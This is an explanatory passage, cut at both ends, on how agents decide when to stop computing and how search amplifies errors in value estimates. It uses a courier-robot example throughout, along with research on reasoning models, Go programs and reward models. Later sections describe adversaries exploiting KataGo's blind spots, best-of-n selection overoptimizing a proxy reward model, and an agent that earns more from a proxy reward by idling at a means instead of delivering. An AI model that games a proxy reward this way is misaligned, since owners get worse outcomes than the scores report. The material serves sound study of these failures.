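If the inner loop never runs, the program acts on the heuristic alone. Because `choice` always holds an option, the program can stop at any deadline. More time usually gives a better answer. Computer scientists call such procedures anytime algorithms.

A robot can apply its utility function directly only where its search reaches a final outcome, such as a completed delivery. If the search stops halfway down the corridor, the robot has to use a value estimate instead. AlphaZero likewise scores finished games by the rules and all other positions with its neural network. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero uses the network's estimate even for finished games, because it has no access to the rules during the search. An owner who has written down scores for deliveries should follow AlphaZero and have the robot use those scores whenever its search reaches a completed delivery.

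### Choosing which options to examine

AlphaZero's search consists of many simulated lines of play. Each one starts from the present position and, at every position *s* already in the tree, follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*(*s*, *a*) | Average score of the simulations that have tried the move | The world model predicts where each simulation ends; the utility function or value function scores it |
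| *P*(*s*, *a*) | Probability of the move before any search | The fast policy |
| *N*(*s*, *a*) | Number of simulations that have tried the move | The search's own records |
| *c* | Weight of the policy relative to the scores | The designer |

The fraction gives every move a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy assigns a higher probability. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the choice of move gradually depends more on the scores and less on the policy. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, scores it and updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

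The rule adds values to a bonus based on probabilities, so the values need a suitable scale. MuZero rescales them to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Its *c* starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Suppose the courier searches this way after a "wet" reading in the original building, where the short corridor is worth −3.5 and the long one 8. These values become 0.55 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 for a damaged parcel to 1 for an on-time delivery. The heuristic gives the short corridor a probability of 90% and the long one 10%. If each simulation returns the corridor's average value and an untried corridor counts as 0, the search tries the short corridor 35 times before it tries the long one. It then stays with the long one, which overtakes the short one in visits after 71 simulations. If the heuristic had given the long corridor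 only 1%, the search would not have tried it in 800 simulations.

A good policy greatly reduces how much an agent has to calculate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

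### Stopping at a good enough option

The selection rule determines what to examine next but not when to stop. Most programs of this kind run a fixed number of simulations, which *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) calls the planning budget. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari while generating its training games. With a fixed budget, the program spends as much time on an obvious move as on a difficult one.

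*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this gap to the origin of such rules in the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and loses money on every bad one. In a simulation, examining a bad option takes no more computation than examining a good one, so rules designed for gamblers neglect options with low estimates more than they should. The rules also assume that the gambler plays forever, whereas an agent has to stop thinking and act.

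Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, suggested stopping at the first option that reaches a preset "aspiration level", which he called satisficing. Suppose the courier robot has an aspiration level of 7.5 and considers the short corridor first. In the dry building, where 2% of floors are wet, the short corridor is worth 9.7, so the robot takes it. Where 20% are wet, the short corridor is worth only 7.0, so the robot considers the long corridor, which is worth 8, and takes that. But if it had considered the long corridor first in the dry building, it would have settled for 8 and missed the better option.

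The aspiration level should depend on how much utility the robot loses by examining another option. Suppose the robot examines options one at a time, each equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 10, and can always go back to the best one so far. If that one has utility *r*, the next option beats it with probability (10 − *r*)/10, and when it does, the average improvement is (10 − *r*)/2. The expected gain from examining one more option is therefore (10 − *r*)²/20. If each examination reduces utility by 0.2, the expected gain equals the loss at *r* = 8, so the robot should stop at the first option with a utility of at least 8. If each examination reduces utility by 0.8, the threshold falls to 6.

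Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how real decision-makers behave, but object that it produced no general method for designing an agent. Designers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but the rest of the agent stayed fixed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested satisficing on robots in *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception*. They had people search for treasures in virtual environments, then programmed camera-equipped robots with the best performers' strategies. In fog, planners that tried to optimise failed to finish the search or did very badly, while the human heuristics remained effective. But when each observation carried a penalty, an optimising planner outperformed the human strategies. This suggests that satisficing is most useful when the planner's model no longer fits the conditions,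 as in fog, and less useful when the model is sound and the penalties are known.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed choosing each search step by its own estimated utility. A computation is useful if it leads the agent to a better choice. Let μ*ᵢ* be the agent's present estimate of the expected utility of option *i*, and μ*ᵢ*′ its estimate after the computation. If the agent will act immediately afterwards, the value of the computation is

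$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - \text{cost}.$$

The expectation is over the possible results of the computation, which the agent doesn't know in advance. If no result could change the agent's choice, the first two terms are equal and the computation wastes time, however much it would improve the estimates.

Until now the courier has read its sensor and calculated for free. Suppose that doing so delays it enough to cost 0.5 per delivery. (Reading a sensor gathers information and calculating only processes it, but the formula treats both the same way.) The table gives the average score of three programs in three buildings:

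| Wet floors | Always short | Always long | Check, before cost | Check, after cost | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.70 | 8 | 9.74 | 9.24 | Always short |
| 20% | 7.00 | 8 | 9.18 | 8.68 | Check |
| 50% | 2.50 | 8 | 8.25 | 7.75 | Always long |

When 2% of floors are wet, checking gains only 0.04 per trip, so the robot should rely on the heuristic alone. When 20% are wet, checking gains 2.18 over the heuristic, but the heuristic does worse than always taking the long corridor. A robot that knows how often floors are wet would therefore take the long corridor if it couldn't check. Checking gains 1.18 over that, or 0.68 after subtracting the 0.5 lost by checking. In the original building, where half the floors are wet, checking gains 0.25 over the long corridor, which is less than the 0.5 lost, so the robot should take the long corridor without checking.

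If checking lowers utility by 0.5, it is worthwhile when between about 6% and 42% of floors are wet. The gain from checking is highest when 13% are wet, because both corridors are then equally good without a check. It is 1.39 at that point, before subtracting the 0.5. In general, thinking is most useful when the agent is unsure which option is better and a mistake would lose a lot of utility.

The formula values a computation as if the agent will act right after it, so an agent that follows it can stop too early. Suppose that 1% of floors are wet and each reading reduces utility by only 0.01. After one "wet" reading, the short corridor is still the better choice, so the formula gives a single reading a value of −0.01. But after two "wet" readings with independent errors, the floor has a 45% chance of being wet and the short corridor is worth only 3.25. If the robot takes one reading, and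 a second only if the first is "wet", it gains about 0.09 per delivery and loses about 0.01 to the readings. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best possible rule would stop.

Russell and Wefald also acknowledged that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. Yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

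The value of computation also limits how much an agent should think. Hay and colleagues prove that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. In the dry building, a courier that always knew the state of the floor would average 9.96, which is 0.26 more than the heuristic achieves. Each check loses 0.5, so the best rule averages at most 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52 checks per delivery. Any rule that starts with a check makes at least one per delivery, so the best rule is never to check.

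This is only an average, and one decision can take much longer. In one example, the best rule keeps simulating for as long as the evidence for two options is nearly balanced, and the evidence can return to balance any number of times. The agent may use more time than the decision is worth, because the time already used doesn't affect whether another simulation is worthwhile. It will eventually stop with probability 1.

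### The regress objection and bounded optimality

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the robot had to check whether that calculation was worthwhile, it would need another calculation, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that finding the best way to deliberate about a decision is often harder than making the decision.

One solution is to work out in advance when calculating is worthwhile. The courier's owner can work out once that checking is worthwhile when between 6% and 42% of floors are wet, and the robot then only has to compare the share of wet floors with those two limits. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes how to treat the choice of what to compute, and when to stop, as a separate decision problem. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are to run a computation, which carries a penalty, or to stop thinking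 and act. An agent can learn a policy for this problem as it can for any other decision problem.

Such a policy is a heuristic about thinking, and it can become outdated just as a heuristic about corridors can. If the dry building's floors became wet 20% of the time, a robot that never checks its sensor would need some other sign that it should start, such as the share of damaged parcels, which would rise from 1% to 10%.

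Russell and Subramanian respond to this regress by having the designer score whole programs instead of single decisions. Under their standard, bounded optimality, the time a program takes counts towards its score. The regress doesn't arise because the highest-scoring program doesn't have to prove that any of its deliberations was worthwhile.

The rule with the best overall score can still make poor individual decisions. In the dry building, "Always take the short corridor" scores higher than the alternatives, but it ruins one parcel in a hundred, including some that a check would have saved. The best rule also depends on the machine. If a faster processor reduced the penalty for a check to 0.03, checking would be slightly better even in the dry building.

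Russell and Subramanian work out exactly which program is best for agents that choose among ready-made procedures with known running times and qualities. If the deadline is known, it is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second reduces utility by the same amount, it is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost while it runs, as in the courier's table.

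An uncertain deadline can change which procedure an agent should run. "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" illustrates this with a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine is sure to have 7 seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its average quality is 0.21. The five-second procedure has a 50% chance of finishing and a higher average quality of 0.25.

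Bounded optimality moves the hard problem from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best of an enormous number of programs. The designer has more time than the agent but may still not find it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any other program does on the original machine.

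### How language models allocate reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their designers face the same problem of when to stop. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well six open models time their stopping on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each question, cut each chain about every 256 tokens (word fragments), and had the model answer 16 times from each point.

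On average, the models generated 64.3% of their reasoning tokens after their accuracy first peaked, and their final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. The amount of extra reasoning did not predict the size of the drop. On a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, while on graduate-level science questions 61.4% came after it and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. The true drops are probably smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

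Guan and colleagues then calculated how well three kinds of stopping rule could do if given the measured accuracies in advance. Full reasoning reached 72.3%.

| Rule | What it decides | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | For each question, whether to reason at all | 71.4% | 73% |
| Fixed budget | For each question, how many tokens to allow | 35.0% | 76% |
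| Early exit | For each chain of reasoning, when to stop | 14.2% | 81% |

The courier's choice of whether to check is a form of routing, and applying the value of computation after every step is a form of early exit. The large advantage of early exit suggests that an agent could gain a lot by reconsidering as it goes, but in practice it has to estimate the accuracies. The researchers tested three published methods, including one of each kind, and all of them fell short of these limits.

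Models can also think too little. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models tend to reason for too long about simple problems and inadequately about complex ones. Even a long answer may contain too little thought about any one idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking because the models abandoned lines of reasoning too early.

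These figures don't prove that length or switching causes the errors, since hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different stopping points within the same chain of reasoning.

Difficulty alone does not determine how much reasoning a question needs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and long reasoning hurt performance only on complex tasks. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best reasoning length for each question and rewards the model during training for approaching it. The method's best results were a 52.6% reduction in reasoning length and a 16.6% increase in accuracy.

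More reasoning helps least when the model has misperceived the situation. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear relation between reasoning length and accuracy on tests that depend mainly on reading an image correctly.

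## What wrong rankings cost and how search can amplify them

Extra calculation helps only if the scores it compares are roughly right. When the courier robot's value function is wrong, searching more widely can even add to the damage, because it gives the robot more chances to find an option that the function overrates. All this can happen while the heuristic still aims at the utility function. (A heuristic that has come to pursue something else is a separate problem.)

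### The largest possible loss

Suppose the value function is never wrong by more than ε, measured against the value of each state under the best policy. The robot acts greedily, which means that it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Its largest possible loss follows in four steps:

1. Each option's score contains the estimate for the next state multiplied by γ, so the score is wrong by at most γε.
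2. In the worst case, the robot overrates the option it chooses by γε and underrates the best option by the same amount. One choice therefore loses at most 2γε.
3. The robot then faces the same problem in the next state. If *L* is the largest loss from any state, *L* ≤ 2γε + γ*L*.
4. Solving for *L* gives

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit this result to Singh and Yee. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends it to agents that score a gamble by a measure of its risk instead of its average.

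With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18, so a small error in the estimates can lead to a large loss. Suppose the courier robot has finished its round. It can dock at its charger, where nothing more happens, or wait in a doorway, where it loses 1.79 per step for blocking people. Both places have a true value of 0, because the robot can leave the doorway for the charger at any time. But its heuristic estimates are 1 for the doorway and −1 for the charger. Waiting scores −1.79 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.89 and docking scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so the robot waits. It makes the same choice at every later step, for a total discounted loss of 17.9.

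The bound compares the estimates with the values of the best policy, while learned values describe the robot's current policy and may be far from those of the best one. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* proves Howard's 1960 theorem that an agent acting greedily on the exact values of its current policy does at least as well as that policy from every state, and better from at least one state unless the policy was already optimal.

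### What looking further ahead changes

If the robot looks *h* steps ahead before it uses the value function, the estimate's error reaches the score multiplied by γ^*h* instead of γ. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as acting greedily on an improved value function, the one that *h* − 1 steps of exact planning would produce. Each of those steps shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the bound becomes

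$$L \le \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

It falls from 18 for one step to about 7 for ten steps. In the doorway, two steps are enough. Waiting twice scores −2.59, waiting once and then docking scores −2.60, and docking at once scores −0.81, so the robot docks.

This improvement requires a correct world model and a search that misses no sequence within the horizon. Sikchi and colleagues add a term for a model that puts up to a share ε*ₘ* of the probability in the wrong place at each step. The error in a score is then at most

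$$\gamma^H\varepsilon + R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, t\,\varepsilon_m + \gamma^H H\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max},$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest reward and *V*ₘₐₓ the highest value. The first term shrinks as the robot looks further ahead, but the others together grow, because the model's mistakes accumulate. The table shows the largest possible loss when γ is 0.9, ε is 1, rewards run from 0 to 10 and values from 0 to 100.

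| Steps of look-ahead | Correct model | Model wrong by 0.1% per step | Model wrong by 0.2% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 19.2 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 18.7 | 30.4 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 34.1 |

With the less accurate model, looking further ahead raises the bound. Sikchi and colleagues divide by 1 − γ^*H*, which suits a robot that carries out all *H* steps of a plan before replanning. The table divides by 1 − γ because a robot that replans after every step can repeatedly take the unrewarding first step of a new plan without ever reaching the later steps that were supposed to make it worthwhile. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that even the one-step bound needs extra terms for a faulty model, one of which grows with the gap between the highest and lowest values.

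These are worst cases, and most robots will lose far less. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead helps when the value function is worse than the model, which they think is usually the case when the agent has little data. In their experiments on simulated robots, looking ahead greatly reduced how much experience the agent needed.

Search can also make the heuristic less accurate if the designer trains it on the results in the wrong way. Suppose the robot picks an action by looking ten steps ahead, then updates its estimate for the present state from the reward and its old, unsearched estimate for the next state. Efroni and colleagues construct a case in which this update multiplies the largest error by γ + γ^*h*, which is 1.25 here. The error can grow because the search may have chosen the action because of an outcome ten steps away, which the old estimate does not account for.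 Efroni and colleagues fix this by using the value that the search has just calculated for the next state. The error then shrinks to at most 0.35 of its former size, provided the robot's initial estimates are low enough.

### The horizon effect

Chess has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the bound doesn't fall with depth. In 1973 the chess programmer Hans Berliner described a mistake that programs make because their search stops at a fixed depth, and named it the horizon effect. A program that can't prevent a loss may delay it until just past the point where the search ends, and then act as if the loss had been prevented.

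Suppose a chess program searches four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). Its bishop, worth three pawns, is trapped and will be captured within those four half-moves, so most moves score −3. But the program can also sacrifice a pawn to make a threat that the opponent has to answer. This takes two half-moves and delays the bishop's capture beyond the search limit, so the program scores the line at −1. It sacrifices the pawn, and on its next turn the bishop is still trapped. If it can do this once more, it loses two pawns as well as the bishop and ends up five pawns down instead of three.

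A program that searches six half-moves ahead would find that one sacrifice only delays the loss. But two sacrifices in a row would push the loss beyond the end of its search, so it would score that line at −2, which is better than −3. It would have to search eight half-moves ahead to find that the bishop is lost in every line. Shannon's rule of following captures to their end helps if the opponent can take the bishop immediately, but not if a quiet move has to come first.

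The value function in this example may score nearly every position correctly. But the search looks through many lines for the highest score, so it finds the one that is scored too high because the value function doesn't account for a trapped bishop.

### Games in which deeper search chooses worse moves

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found that programs playing artificial games made worse decisions when they looked further ahead, even though the heuristic was equally accurate at every depth. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

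A small example shows how search can amplify errors. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the program, each player always has two moves, and a player who can win has exactly one winning move. The heuristic misjudges each position with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. On the program's turn, if both moves lose, the program wrongly rates the position as won whenever the heuristic misjudges at least one of the resulting positions, which happens 19% of the time. If one move wins, the program wrongly rates the position as lost only when the heuristic misjudges the result of that move and judges the other correctly, which happens 9% of the time. The opponent's turn has the same effect in the other direction. After both turns, the program misjudges both won and lost positions about 17% of the time, up from 10%.

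The table shows how this affects a choice between a winning and a losing move, assuming the program tosses a coin when the two look equal.

| Further half-moves searched | Average error rate | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |
| 6 | 36% | 64% |

The error bound doesn't help here, because mistaking a win for a loss is already the largest possible error. Such errors become more frequent as the search goes deeper.

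Programs for real games seldom have this problem. Chess programs such as Deep Blue owed much of their success to deeper search. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, report that Nau and colleagues reconciled the competing explanations in 2010. They found pathology to be strongest under three conditions:

- Each position offers many moves.
- Positions close together in the game have unrelated values.
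- The heuristic can return only a few different scores.

The second condition fails in most real games, where a good position usually leads to other good ones. In the example, if both of the program's moves won, it would believe it was losing only if it misjudged both resulting positions, which would happen 1% of the time. Studies of artificial games have confirmed that making the values of neighbouring positions similar is enough to remove the pathology from ordinary game-tree search.

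Another remedy is to use a heuristic that detects early when a game is decided. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluation functions. The function that detected wins only at the very end of the game produced pathology, while the one that detected them at various depths did not. Chess also allows early detection, since a player can be checkmated, or hopelessly behind, long before the longest possible game would end.

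Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether the same thing can happen to searches that average many simulated lines of play. They used UCT, a relative of AlphaZero's search that has no learned policy to guide it. In their artificial games, a won position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and a "critical rate" sets how often the other moves lose it. They generated 500 games for each setting, drew the heuristic's scores from the distribution that a strong chess program produces, and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 simulations.

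When every wrong move was fatal, more simulations led to worse decisions in every setting tested. At a critical rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest in games with many moves per position and in searches that spread their effort evenly. At 0.5 it almost disappeared. UCT can also provably deteriorate even with a perfect heuristic if its settings make it explore too evenly. Far below the root, the share of won positions becomes the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

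Nguyen and Ramanujan found a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, yet chess programs benefit from search. They leave open whether UCT shows pathology in real applications, and recommend that users plot the quality of its decisions against its search budget before relying on it. The advice also applies to the designer of a courier agent, because researchers have found lookahead pathology in path-finding, which has no opponent.

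### The optimizer's curse

Even without look-ahead, a decision maker that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less value than it estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if no single estimate is biased. The top option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

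*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. The agent therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best option, and the latter overestimate averages zero.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The courier has 30 options at each step of its round, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for that many.

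Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, though choosing wrongly among them does no harm. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for unequal options after finding an error in their simulation. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average (first published as 0.22). If the true values are −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.07 on average.

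Usually the true values vary from option to option as well. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from error, so an option with an estimate of *x* has a true value of *x*/2 on average.

| Number of options | Estimate of the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
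|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 100 options, the agent expects 3.55 from its choice but gets 1.77 on average. Choosing the highest estimate is still sensible, since an option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and a longer list still leads to a better choice. But the overestimate can affect decisions when the agent compares its choice with an option whose value it knows more accurately. For example, a courier that expects 3.55 from a new route would give up a familiar route worth 2.5 and lose 0.73 on average.

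The curse also distorts the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal models a charity evaluator to show how an uncertain option can rank above a better one. Suppose the true values of the courier's routes again follow a standard normal distribution. One route has an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 2. The first is worth 1.6 on average and the second only 0.6, so the robot picks the wrong one if it ranks them by their estimates. Shrinking each estimate according to its reliability would correct this.

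Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the robot underestimates how wet the whole building is, it may overrate every shortcut by about the same amount, so its preference among them stays the same. Smith and Winkler therefore expect less disappointment when the errors are positively correlated and more when they are negatively correlated.

### Why a few very large errors are worse

So far, picking from a longer list has always produced a better choice on average. This depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common, a longer list can make the choice worse.

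To imitate a heavy tail, suppose 99% of the estimates have the same errors as before, but 1% have errors ten times as large. For example, the courier's camera might occasionally mistake a glass wall for an open passage. The next table compares the average true value of whichever option has the highest estimate.

| Number of options | All errors normal | 1% of errors ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
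| 10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.24 |

A list of ten options rarely includes one with a very large error, but a list of 1,000 includes about ten, and one of them nearly always ranks first. Its high estimate is almost entirely due to error, so it is hardly better than an option picked at random.

When estimates are very high, the average true value then falls as the estimate rises. It is 1.9 for an estimate of 4, 0.3 for an estimate of 6, and less than 0.1 for an estimate of 8. True values as high as 4 are so rare that a large error is more likely to explain a very high estimate. When all the errors were normal, an estimate of 8 implied an average true value of 4, and a higher estimate always meant a better option on average.

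A designer therefore needs to know how large the rare errors are. The average error and tests on typical cases show little about them. Search makes this more urgent, because a courier that looks only three steps ahead compares 27,000 estimates.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs provide the clearest evidence that an excellent heuristic can be badly wrong in rare situations. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search like AlphaZero's and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and over 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

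The adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo's network misjudges, in which a group of stones forms a closed loop. KataGo rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to win in the same way, and the method also worked against several other superhuman programs.

KataGo can evaluate nearly every position that normally arises correctly and still lose these games, because an opponent can steer play into the positions it evaluates worst. The ε in the error bound is likewise the largest error across all states, including rare ones.

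Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. They also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame. Each defence faced a newly trained adversary:

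| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known losing positions (version of December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more training (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained versions of KataGo reliably beat the original adversary, but new adversaries exploited variants of the same weakness that looked much alike to a human. The final adversary in the third row needed only 26% of the computing power that went into the defender. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its errors.

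More search reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, and in 4% when it ran 4,096. Other adversaries still won about half their games at 65,536 simulations, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. The search uses the same network to choose which lines to examine and to score them, so it can miss the danger until the network detects it.

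If a courier robot compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the highest score, its search can find its worst errors even though no opponent is looking for them.

### Search guided by learned judges

Researchers can test this directly with language models, because designers often train a second model to score the first one's answers. A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and a verifier predicts whether it is correct. The simplest way to use either is best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the designer keeps the highest-scoring one.

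In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far such selection can go before it does harm. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and selected answers with those. As they selected more strongly, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed

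$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and selecting beyond that point makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested verifiers that guide a search while the model is still working. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school-level and competition mathematics. The search went as follows:

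1. The model writes several versions of the first step of a solution.
2. A verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best *b*.
3. The model writes eight continuations of each, and the verifier again keeps the best *b*.
4. This repeats until *b* solutions are complete.

One type of verifier estimated the probability that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, so it was a value function. The other estimated whether each step was correct. Yu and colleagues compared the search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes *b* solutions from start to finish, and counted the problems for which at least one solution was correct.

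The verifier helped when the search produced a single solution, but not when it produced 32. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of search over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on competition problems. The last row is for a model and verifiers trained only on easier problems.

| Difficulty | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | Step checker, 1 solution | Step checker, 32 solutions |
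|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value function, the disadvantage grew steadily as problems got harder, and it was largest on unfamiliar problems. Designers would most want help from search on hard and unfamiliar problems. The search also used more computation, since it generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept.

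To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the failed searches that had used the value function. They had the model complete each partial solution several times and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the model had produced valid partial solutions at every step, but at some point the verifier ranked all of them too low and the search discarded them. Giving the verifier more candidates barely improved its selections and sometimes made them worse, even though more problems now had at least one valid candidate.

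The comparison somewhat favours repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct. Someone still has to identify the correct one, which is easy if a computer can check the answer and hard otherwise. A designer who uses the same faulty verifier to pick the final answer may lose much of the advantage of repeated sampling. Both language models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

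## When heuristics become goals of their own

The courier robot's wrong rankings have so far been mistakes about how to get what its owner wants, but an agent can also come to pursue a heuristic for its own sake. An agent pursues terminal goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only because they lead to something else. The most direct way to turn a heuristic into a goal is to write an instrumental goal into the utility function as if it were terminal.

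### A small reward for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. In courier terms, the robot waits in the mail room (the "common state"), where it earns 0 per step. At each step there is a small chance ε that it gets a parcel and reaches the recipient's doorway (the instrumental goal). Standing there earns −1 per step because it blocks other people. The robot can stay in the doorway or hand over the parcel (the terminal goal), which earns a large reward *M* and sends it back to the mail room.

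The owner wants the highest average reward per step. Let *M* be 20 and ε be 1/50. On average, a robot that always moves on spends 50 steps in the mail room, one in the doorway and one handing over the parcel, so it earns 19 every 52 steps. The worst it can do is stand in the doorway forever.

Now suppose the owner wants to encourage the robot to get as far as the doorway, and writes a proxy reward that pays 1 there instead of −1:

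| Behaviour | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the doorway | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Always move on | 0.40 | 0.37 |

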